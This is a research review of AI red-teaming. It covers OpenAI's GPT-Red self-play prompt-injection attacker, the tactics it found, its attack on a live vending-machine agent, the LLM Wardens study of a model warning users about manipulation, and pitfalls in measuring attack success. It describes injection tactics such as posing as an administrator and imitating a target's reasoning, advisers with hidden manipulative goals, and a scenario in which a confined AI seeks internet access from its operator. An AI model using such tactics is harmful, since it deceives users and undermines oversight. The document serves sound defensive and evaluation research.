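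OpenAI says these checks are highly effective, but it bases this claim on examining examples and gives no error rate. Some attackers in the direct-injection experiments exploited ambiguous rules by asking for something reasonable that the scoring program would still count as a violation, which shows a flaw in the test more than a weakness in the model.

In indirect scenarios, the defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and completing the original task. This discourages over-refusal within each scenario, whereas discouraging it in the shop assistant required separate harmless examples.

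### Why one defender was not enough

In its early trials, OpenAI used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Perez and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2022. An attacker with only one opponent can keep succeeding with the same strategies for as long as that opponent remains vulnerable to them.

When the attacker faces many defenders that resist different kinds of attack, repeating a single tactic works only some of the time. The attacker gets a higher reward if it first probes each defender and then adapts. The variety of defenders therefore serves the same purpose as the diversity reward that Beutel and colleagues used.

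OpenAI illustrates this with an early version of the attacker, which it trained against nine defenders that did not learn. Attacks that had beaten one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. However, OpenAI doesn't report a diversity score like the one Beutel and colleagues used, or any figures for the single-defender trials, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

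Training the defenders alongside the attacker also mattered. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became good at beating its training opponent but did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself. When both sides learned, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a strategy, dipped as the defender learned to resist that strategy, and rose again with the next one. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker did not simply forget old skills as it learned new ones.

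OpenAI also trained a smaller GPT-5 model as a defender against three kinds of attacker: one that only followed a prompt, one that could also query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest, on direct injections held out of training. This supports the argument in *SecPO* that a defender needs opponents that adapt to it.

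### The tactics it found

Early in training, OpenAI's attackers used simple messages that told the target to ignore its earlier instructions or posed as higher-ranking instructions. A stronger and more complex type of attack emerged later. It imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's claims as conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red succeeded with this tactic in more than 95% of attempts on GPT-5.1.

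The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study mostly used tactics from their instructions. GPT-Red had no list to follow, and it found at least one tactic missing from the catalogue of human persuasion. It passed off untrusted text as the target model's own reasoning. This resembles false authority, which also makes untrusted text look trustworthy, but people have no ordinary way to pass off a sentence as someone else's private thought. The tactic works on a model because the model's instructions, reading material and reasoning all reach it as text.

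Researchers outside OpenAI found a very similar attack at about the same time, so the discovery did not require GPT-Red's scale. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red produces widely varied attacks within a single scenario and that people can steer it with examples or general advice. The company bases both claims on inspection and gives no measurements.

### Against people and an untrained model

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

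GPT-5.5, which hadn't been specially trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack per scenario. It did much better once it could query GPT-5.1 and revise its attack, so some of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from practice against the target. GPT-Red's training also contributed, because GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. GPT-Red also tended to make more queries. OpenAI doesn't describe how many tries or how much feedback the people had, so the gap is a poor measure of relative skill.

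OpenAI states in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red receives a predefined scenario, including the goal and the place to attack, whereas a person testing a product can look for an entry point that nobody has listed.

In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, the researchers said that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses. They sometimes give it an attack that a person discovered and ask it to find all the variations. One of its creators said it is well suited to this because it is extremely persistent in refining an attack. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University, called the results very promising but expected human expertise to remain very important. She said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

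A second comparison used ten tasks in which the attacker had to get private data out of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to succeed at harder ones. Its training seems to matter most on tasks that are too hard for an ordinary capable model, although ten tasks against one agent are a small sample.

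### The vending machine

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a working system. The target, Vendy, is an agent built by the company Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
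- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and practised on a simulation that closely matched it. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three goals. It used false authority, as in the example of the shop assistant and the discount code, by making its message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and by mid-July 2026 new safeguards were in testing.

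The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can also work on a live agent with real stock and customers. It doesn't give a general success rate, because it covered only one agent and OpenAI doesn't report how many live attempts GPT-Red made. Few outsiders would have such an accurate simulation to practise on.

The attack also depended on Vendy accepting a message's claim about who had sent it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that ordinary program code check every action against the logged-in user's permissions. This check should stop an attacker posing as an administrator, however convincing the message is, so developers don't have to rely entirely on training the model to be suspicious.

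### How well GPT-5.6 resists

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper alternative and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI trained the three models on prompt injections that GPT-Red generated after its own self-play training had finished, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in that self-play.

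| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in held-out scenarios | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts on Sol |
| Indirect injections in the rebuilt competition | GPT-Red, with queries to the target | Under 4% of attempts |
| Original attacks from the competition | People, in 2025 | None |
| Hardest held-out sets | Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks | 11% to just under 50% |

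For the hardest sets, OpenAI reports how often the model resisted attacks rather than how often attacks succeeded, with resistance rates above 50% and up to 89%. These results look far worse than 0.05%, mainly because OpenAI built the sets to be difficult. It ran each of a group of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender, ranked them by how often they succeeded, and used the weaker half in GPT-5.6's training and the stronger half in the test.

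Suppose four attacks succeed against the ranking model 5%, 15%, 40% and 80% of the time. Their average success rate is 35%, but GPT-5.6 would train on the first two and be tested on the other two, which average 60%. The resulting score estimates how much training on weak attacks helps against strong ones, not how often a typical attack succeeds. By this measure, training helped GPT-5.6 a good deal, but in the worst case nearly half the attacks still worked.

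The hardest sets also include tasks that OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's prompt-injection training. It held out one collection from each area, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. A model that had only memorised what attacks look like in emails and web pages would probably do badly on them.

Some apparent failures may not be real. OpenAI says ambiguous cases and grading errors sometimes prevent any model from reaching a perfect score, but it doesn't say how many points they account for.

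Direct injections are probably easier to resist because the user's message plainly contradicts a higher-ranking instruction, and the model has learned to follow the higher-ranking one. With an indirect injection, the agent needs information from the same email or web page that contains the attack, so it can't ignore the whole text without failing the task.

GPT-Red had a new chance to adapt to GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. According to TechRepublic, a later update from OpenAI gave success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. OpenAI ran these scenarios without its products' additional safeguards, so the rates should be lower in practice. The rates are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios.

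The absence of successful human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. People wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it, so this is the kind of fixed test that Shi and colleagues found unreliable. The scoring program recorded one success, but a human check showed that this was a scoring error.

### How much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red

GPT-5.6 resists some attacks far better than older models. On attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on all six sets of direct injections that OpenAI tested. Five sets came from OpenAI's own trained attackers and related experiments, and the sixth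 came from Tensor Trust, an online game with human-written attacks on a password-protected model.

GPT-5.6 was trained with GPT-Red's attacks, but it is also more capable than these older models, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets generally resist attacks better. OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks, which would separate the two effects. The experiment with three kinds of attacker is a fairer comparison, but it used a smaller model and measured only direct injections.

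Training probably accounts for most of the rise from 5.2% to 95.9%, because general capability is unlikely to explain a rise that large on one specific tactic. OpenAI already knew about this tactic when it trained GPT-5.6, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle the next tactic an attacker discovers.

OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several of its models before GPT-5.6, which also complicates comparisons between generations. The technical paper says that this began with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement says GPT-5.3. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, which appeared before the paper, repeats the announcement's version. GPT-5.1 is a safe baseline because it predates the method on either account, but GPT-5.2 may have been trained with it.

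OpenAI says in its announcement that the added robustness did not reduce GPT-5.6's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because training included a reward for completing the original task. Figures would still be useful, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only model shows.

### Conversations, images and jailbreaks

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks, and jailbreaks. In the image scenarios, GPT-Red uses an image generator to alter something the agent will see, such as a scanned document or an advertisement on a web page. In the jailbreak scenarios, judges score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe reply.

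MIT Technology Review also describes GPT-Red as weak at back-and-forth conversation and not yet very good with images. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers, by contrast, did well in conversation. GPT-Red's results therefore do not show that GPT-5.6 can resist an attacker that builds up to a harmful request over ten turns.

Later tests suggest that the progress on prompt injection did not by itself extend to such conversations. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August 2026, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that they performed about as well as recent predecessors on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI ran these tests at the lowest reasoning settings and without all of its usual safeguards, and it calls the results directional.

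The same document shows why older tests reveal little about recent progress. The August version of Sol resisted 100% of a set of known injections delivered through connected services such as email, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% and GPT-5.5 Instant 100%, which left almost no room for improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. The earlier figure for indirect injections matches the 3.77% success rate against Sol. OpenAI has retired its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum.

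Astra also did better on jailbreaks, where GPT-Red's training had been limited. OpenAI used attacker models, including GPT-Red, to write a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Half of each test came from an attacker whose messages OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra refused at high rates. It also improved on multi-turn jailbreaks by attackers that OpenAI calls "quite different" from those in its training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company confirmed the gains with its newest internal attackers. These results are better evidence of general resistance than a test with familiar attackers, but OpenAI credits new training techniques and doesn't separate GPT-Red's contribution.

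For an outside test, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its indirect prompt injection competitions in early 2026. The attacks involved coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. An attacker's estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

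Gray Swan's test used attacks that GPT-Red did not write and, like OpenAI's own tests, found an improvement. The test was not fully independent, because Gray Swan ran it with OpenAI, which published the figures. It also used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the improvement.

In OpenAI's own test, the failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect injections fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but in Gray Swan's test it fell only about threefold. The tests count success differently, but this explains little of the gap. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or about three and a half times.

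One possible reason is that Astra has become especially good at resisting the kind of attack GPT-Red writes. Gray Swan's scenarios may also be harder in ways that have nothing to do with GPT-Red, or its scoring may include more errors that no model can avoid. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so outside researchers can't check by running it, but they could train another strong attacker without GPT-Red's messages and let it adapt to both Sol and Astra. If failures again fell much less than in OpenAI's test, Astra's advantage would probably be specific to GPT-Red.

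## Testing a model that warns people of manipulation

Developers can train a language model to resist manipulation, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but people need some other protection. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads along while a person talks to a possibly manipulative one.

After each message from the attacker, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note. The note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the concern and suggests what to do. The warden can't block or change the attacker's messages or see the attacker's private reasoning. The user can ignore its notes. The warden is an ordinary model with written instructions and no special training.

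Here the warden is the model under test. It can fail by missing manipulation, but also by making people distrust honest advice.

### Four decisions and their hidden goals

The researchers recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were fluent in English, had completed at least five earlier studies and were about 30 years old on average. After giving informed consent, they answered questions about their personality and their knowledge of programming, chatbots and investing. Each then made four decisions in random order, usually after discussing them with an AI adviser for 9 to 11 turns.

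Gemini 3 Flash played the adviser. It had a hidden goal in two of each participant's four conversations and gave honest help in the other two, so that participants would be less likely to assume every adviser was manipulative. Only one of the two groups of participants had a warden, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Decision | Attacker's hidden goal | Fall in attacker's success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
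| Which of two candidates to hire | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points |
| What file access to give a coding assistant | Gain access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which strategy to present to a board | Promote a bold plan that the data suggest will pay less | 38 points |
| Which of three simulated funds to invest in | Sell a worse fund that earns the broker a high fee | 45 points |

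Revealing the hidden goals in advance would have spoiled the test, so the researchers explained the design afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, faced the same problem in a study of 1,035 people, some of whom talked to a model with a hidden incentive. They treated this as authorised deception and disclosed the incentive in a debriefing. They also avoided high-stakes topics, and acknowledge that their data may therefore understate how strongly manipulation works when more is at stake.

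### Separating manipulation from good advice

Every scenario has a better and a worse option. An attack succeeds if the user chooses the option set as the hidden goal, which is always the worse one. An honest adviser succeeds if the user chooses the better one, such as hiring the stronger candidate. Talking someone into a better choice therefore never counts as manipulation, and a warden that made users reject all advice would do badly in the honest conversations.

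This measure depends only on what the user decided, so an attacker would still count as successful if its arguments were all true but one-sided. That seems reasonable, since the attacker would also have hidden its real purpose.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a group that decided without an adviser, since some users might have chosen the worse option anyway. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and included a control group that read information cards instead of talking to a model.

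Even so, decisions are a better measure than the number of manipulative messages, because a warden could be good at spotting manipulative language and still do little to protect anyone. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Shen and colleagues compared nine scores from existing detection methods with how much people's beliefs moved. Only one score correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137).

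### Results with real users

In conversations with real users, the attacker reached its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden model to warn them of manipulation, and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was statistically significant in every scenario except hiring. Without a warden, the attacker succeeded about as often in hiring as in the other scenarios, but the warnings were less effective there.

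The warden also led users in honest conversations to make the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. In the hiring scenario, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it treated the honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as suspicious and encouraged some users to focus on avoiding the worst outcome.

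Not all of these effects were harmful. Users who became wary of giving the honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file. In the board scenario, users with a warden chose the better plan more often even when the adviser was honest.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common attacks are. If every bad decision is equally costly and a share $q$ of conversations involves an attacker, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

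$$35.0\,q > 8.6\,(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 20%. Half of the conversations in the study were attacks, but the share in everyday use is probably much lower. A warden would then need to raise fewer false alarms, or run only where a successful attack would be especially costly, as with access to private files.

Users rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. That trust helps when the warden's warnings are correct, but it also gives false alarms more influence over them.

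In one of the two attacks on each participant, the attacker also received the participant's personality scores and questionnaire answers. This made no significant difference in any scenario. However, the estimated effects ranged from a fall of 18.8 points in hiring to a rise of 20.1 points in the board pitch, so the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit to the attacker.

### COAX-Bench and its simulated users

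The researchers also built COAX-Bench, in which a language model takes the user's place. This let them test many more scenarios and models than they could with paid participants. The benchmark has 14 scenarios, including the four from the user study. In others, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a subscription it doesn't need, a doctor presses a hospital to prioritize a board member's spouse, and a confined AI system asks its safety operator for internet access.

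Each simulated user has a role and a personality profile. After eight turns, it must choose from a fixed set of options, and a program records the choice. In the main experiment, the researchers had the strongest model in each of seven model families try to manipulate the weakest model in the same family. They ran 9,408 conversations, including honest ones for comparison.

| | Real users | Simulated users |
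|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 4 | 14 |
| Attacker's success without a warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| Attacker's success with a warden | 30.4% | 12.3% |
| Fall in right decisions in honest conversations | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

False alarms did more harm here. By the same calculation as before, attacks would have to make up about 40% of conversations for the warden to prevent more bad decisions than it caused. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios, personalities and model families gives a smaller estimate of this harm, 10.7 points.

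The warden didn't need to be as capable as the attacker. With a weak warden, from the same tier as the simulated user, the attacker succeeded 13.5% of the time, a drop of 21.2 points. The rate was 12.8% with a mid-tier warden and 10.8% with one as strong as the attacker. These figures are all for simulated users. Real users had only Gemini 2.5 Flash as a warden, which COAX-Bench places in the middle tier, so the study doesn't show that the weakest wardens would protect people.

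In a separate comparison, the attacker's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical, with no warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

### Can models stand in for people?

The two experiments used different scenarios and attackers, so the difference between 65.4% and 34.7% doesn't by itself show that models are harder to manipulate than people. Simulated success rates ranged from below 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models. An earlier set of simulations by ERA, the fellowship programme that supported the research, used 11 scenarios and had a starting rate of about 51%.

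For a fairer comparison, Wachowiak and colleagues reran the four user-study scenarios with the same attacker and warden, and with several weak and mid-tier models as users. Without a warden, the simulated users were somewhat harder to manipulate than people, although their average rate was close to people's in every scenario except file access. Any single model predicted people's behavior poorly because it made much the same decision in every run.

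The gap was larger with a warden because the simulated users followed its advice extremely closely. The warden had a similar effect on people only in the investment scenario. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that COAX-Bench is useful for stress-testing wardens and comparing their designs, but not for estimating how susceptible people are to manipulation.

Even comparisons between designs may be unreliable if the simulated users obey almost any advice. The 23-point advantage of a full explanation, for example, might be much smaller with real people, who can tire of long warnings and ignore them. The researchers say this result needs a new user study.

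Other work suggests that models and people also respond to different kinds of argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models' judgements agreed with these reports only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.079 to 0.178). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

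Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested simulated users with a persuader that only restated its claim. This repetition changed the opinions of ordinary model targets more than GPT-5's arguments did. The repetitive persuader ranked first of six on one type of model target and second on the other, ahead of most of the leading models. The small open models in Tan and colleagues' study had the same weakness.

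In conversations, people tended to change their beliefs less when messages relied more on authority. This pattern appeared in a sample of 32 people and in an older set of 750 debates, but it is only a correlation. Authority was, however, among the most effective techniques when Zeng and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues attacked models, though they measured compliance with harmful requests rather than changes of opinion.

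Artificial targets can also make a persuader look weaker than it is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders reveal selected facts to win support for a policy proposal. When OpenAI's o3 had to find out what its target knew and wanted, it did no better than chance against a program that responded only to relevant facts. With people as targets, o3 did better than human persuaders, and clearly so when it could see what the target knew and valued. People can respond to rhetoric that the program was built to ignore, so a test on the program alone would have missed much of o3's ability.

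### Attackers tuned only on simulated users

An attacker trained on simulated users learns whatever changes their decisions. If they give in to repetition, it will learn to repeat itself, and its measured success rate will rise even if it gets no better at manipulating real people.

The closest experiment on this problem trained helpful assistants rather than attackers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a model instructed to play a user and another with the same model fine-tuned on messages from real users. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no measurable gain, although its scores with the role-playing model had improved. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won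 58.1%.

Using a larger role-playing model did not help, and greater capability doesn't reliably close the gap between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did.

If the same holds for attackers as for assistants, training an attacker on role-playing models could make it only slightly better at misleading people, while training it on a simulator built from human conversations could help more. The evidence is indirect, because Suh and colleagues trained small assistants and measured which one people preferred, not which one could mislead them.

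Testing an attacker on unfamiliar simulated users is an easy but partial check. Suh and colleagues' assistants from role-play training did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, which was consistent with their failure to improve with people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader trained by reinforcement learning did work on models it had not encountered in training. But models may share weaknesses that people don't have, so success across models can't establish that the persuader would work on people or has learned a general persuasive skill.

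An attacker trained against models could still manipulate people even if its training transferred poorly to them, since Gemini 3 Flash reached its goal with most unprotected users without any special training in manipulation. Poor transfer may be a bigger danger to the defence, because a warden trained to stop attacks that work on models could miss the ones that work on people.

A direct test would try the same attacker on consenting people before and after training it on simulated users, each time with and without a warden. It would also show how well the warden works against an attacker that has been trained against it, which neither experiment in *LLM Wardens* measured.

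## What the success rates measure

The headline figures in the persuasion and attack studies range from 0.05% to 97.14%, but they measure different things. The table lists seven cases.

| Case | Who chose the tactics | Target | Side trained | What counted as success | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion catalogue | Researchers, from a list of 40 | GPT-4 | Attacker | Top harm rating from a model judge | 92% of 50 requests, with up to 400 messages each |
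| Multi-step red-teaming | Attacker, with a reward for variety | GPT-4 Turbo | Attacker | A filter for unsafe content flags the reply | 79% of attempts |
| Seven principles | Researchers, one cue at a time | Three small reasoning models | Neither | Partial or full help, according to a model judge | 51.3% of conversations |
| Reasoning-model attackers | Attacker, mostly from tactics in its instructions | Nine chat models | Neither | Top harm score from three model judges | 97.14% of 70 requests, with 360 chances each |
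| Balanced training | Researchers, using three kinds of appeal | Llama 3.1 70B | Target | The target adopts a false answer | 22.7% of questions |
| GPT-Red | Attacker, through self-play | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacker and GPT-5.6 | The target breaks a rule or carries out the attacker's goal | 84% of scenarios on GPT-5.1, 0.05% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Warden | Attacker, given a hidden goal | 120 people | Neither | The user's decision matches the attacker's goal | 65.4% of conversations, or 30.4% with a warden |

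### Which rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and are both measured accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They find this mistake in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The 89% was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% on a single reply.

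The two highest rates in the table are both shares of requests, but the studies measured them differently. The 92% (from "A catalogue of human persuasion techniques turned into test prompts") comes from repeated messages to one model. The 97.14% (from "Reasoning models as unsupervised attackers") pools replies from nine models, and the weakest of them accounts for most of the total. The studies also used different requests and judges. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their rate with those of other studies because researchers use different methods to decide what counts as a jailbreak.

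"OpenAI's GPT-Red" reports attack success rates of 84% for GPT-5.1 and 0.05% for GPT-5.6. The first is the share of scenarios in which indirect injections succeeded, and the second is the share of attempts in which direct injections succeeded, so the drop doesn't measure progress between the two models.

Two success rates with the same denominator can still differ because they were measured on different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from a large jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues. OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited answering one of them and clearly allowed answering two, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, their highest for those models.

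Comparisons within one study are usually safer, because the researchers can hold the requests, the judge and the number of tries constant. Two examples are the rise from 35.3% to 51.3% when Meincke and colleagues added a persuasive cue, and the fall from 65.4% to 30.4% when users had a warden.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts may give an attacker a high overall chance of success even when the success rate per attempt is low. The table shows the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% for direct injections and about 3.8% for indirect ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that, at 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks would succeed in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

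| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.05% | At 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |

The formula also helps in judging claims of improvement. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An attacker making independent attempts would need about six times as many to have the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing each attempt by hand but may be a small one for someone using a program.

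However, attempts by one attacker are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the success rate when some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose a target never fails in 90 of 100 scenarios and fails 38% of the time in the other ten, for an average failure rate of 3.8%. After 50 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all ten weak scenarios and none of the others. That is 10% of scenarios, whereas the formula gives 86%.

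Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this unevenness when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average at most settings. But more randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. Two models with the same average rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attacks.

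The formula underestimates the chance of success when the attacker learns from its failures, as GPT-Red does. If 100 failed attempts taught an attacker enough to raise its chance per attempt from 0.05% to 0.5%, its chance of success within 1,000 attempts would be about 99%, compared with 39% for an attacker that learned nothing.

A single "attempt" may also involve many messages. During GPT-Red's training, OpenAI discards the practice queries and scores only the final attack. If OpenAI counts attempts the same way in its tests, 1,000 attempts could involve many thousands of messages to the target. An outsider who sent that many to a live product might be noticed and blocked, but someone with a private copy of the model could practise freely.

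For an attacker who targets many people at once, the expected number of successes is more informative than the chance of at least one. The expected number equals the number of attempts times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. In 10,000 attempts, a 3.8% rate would produce 380 successes on average, and a 0.05% rate would produce five.

### Judge error

When real successes are rare, a judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose an attacker makes 2,000 attempts and succeeds in 20, a rate of 1%. The judge recognises all 20 but marks 5% of the 1,980 failures as successes, which adds 99 false ones. The measured rate is 119 out of 2,000, or about 6%, and only about one in six of the recorded successes is real.

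Now suppose that better training halves the true rate to 0.5%. The measured rate falls only from about 6% to 5.5%, so a real improvement nearly disappears. In general, if $\alpha$ is the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Researchers who know $t$ and $f$ can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but at low rates they need to know $f$ very precisely. In the example, assuming $f$ is 4% instead of 5% would double the estimate from 1% to 2%.

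False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a target never failed but the judge had a 5% false-positive rate, 50 attempts would produce at least one recorded success in 92% of scenarios, assuming the judge's errors were independent. Zeng and colleagues' ten-round test is vulnerable to this because it counts a request as broken after one mistaken verdict in up to 400. Their judge recorded no successes in three rounds against Claude 1 and Claude 2, or about 6,000 messages to each, so it evidently rarely mistook a refusal for harmful help. Vague or partial answers are harder to judge, and the Claude result is little evidence of how accurately the judge classified those.

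A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one model and counts more failures as successes on the other. They cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

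Persuasion can affect the judge as well as the target. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language led model judges to give wrong answers higher scores. An attacker trained with such a judge could therefore earn rewards by misleading the judge instead of the target.

Judge error is a smaller problem when a program can check what happened. In the warden study, a success was a recorded decision, so nobody had to rate how harmful a reply was. Programs that check an agent's actions have a similar advantage, but they can still contain mistakes. If the reported success rate is as low as 0.05%, one false positive in every 2,000 attempts would account for all of it.

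### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts, because developers may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones. Shi and colleagues found this problem when testing defences for Gemini, and a later study tested for it more widely.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

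These rates measure a bad case rather than a typical one. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. A defence that fails under those conditions may still deter a casual attacker.

None of the human attacks from 2025 worked on GPT-5.6, but just under 4% of GPT-Red's adaptive attempts did. These results are directly comparable because the model and the scenarios were the same. Developers can still use fixed sets of attacks as an easy way to check that an old weakness has not returned.

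For years, people were the most effective adaptive attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers at Scale AI attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. On three of the defences, the red-teamers got the models to comply with 52%, 75% and 88% of 240 harmful requests. Six automated methods together succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%, even though a request counted as a success if any of the six worked.

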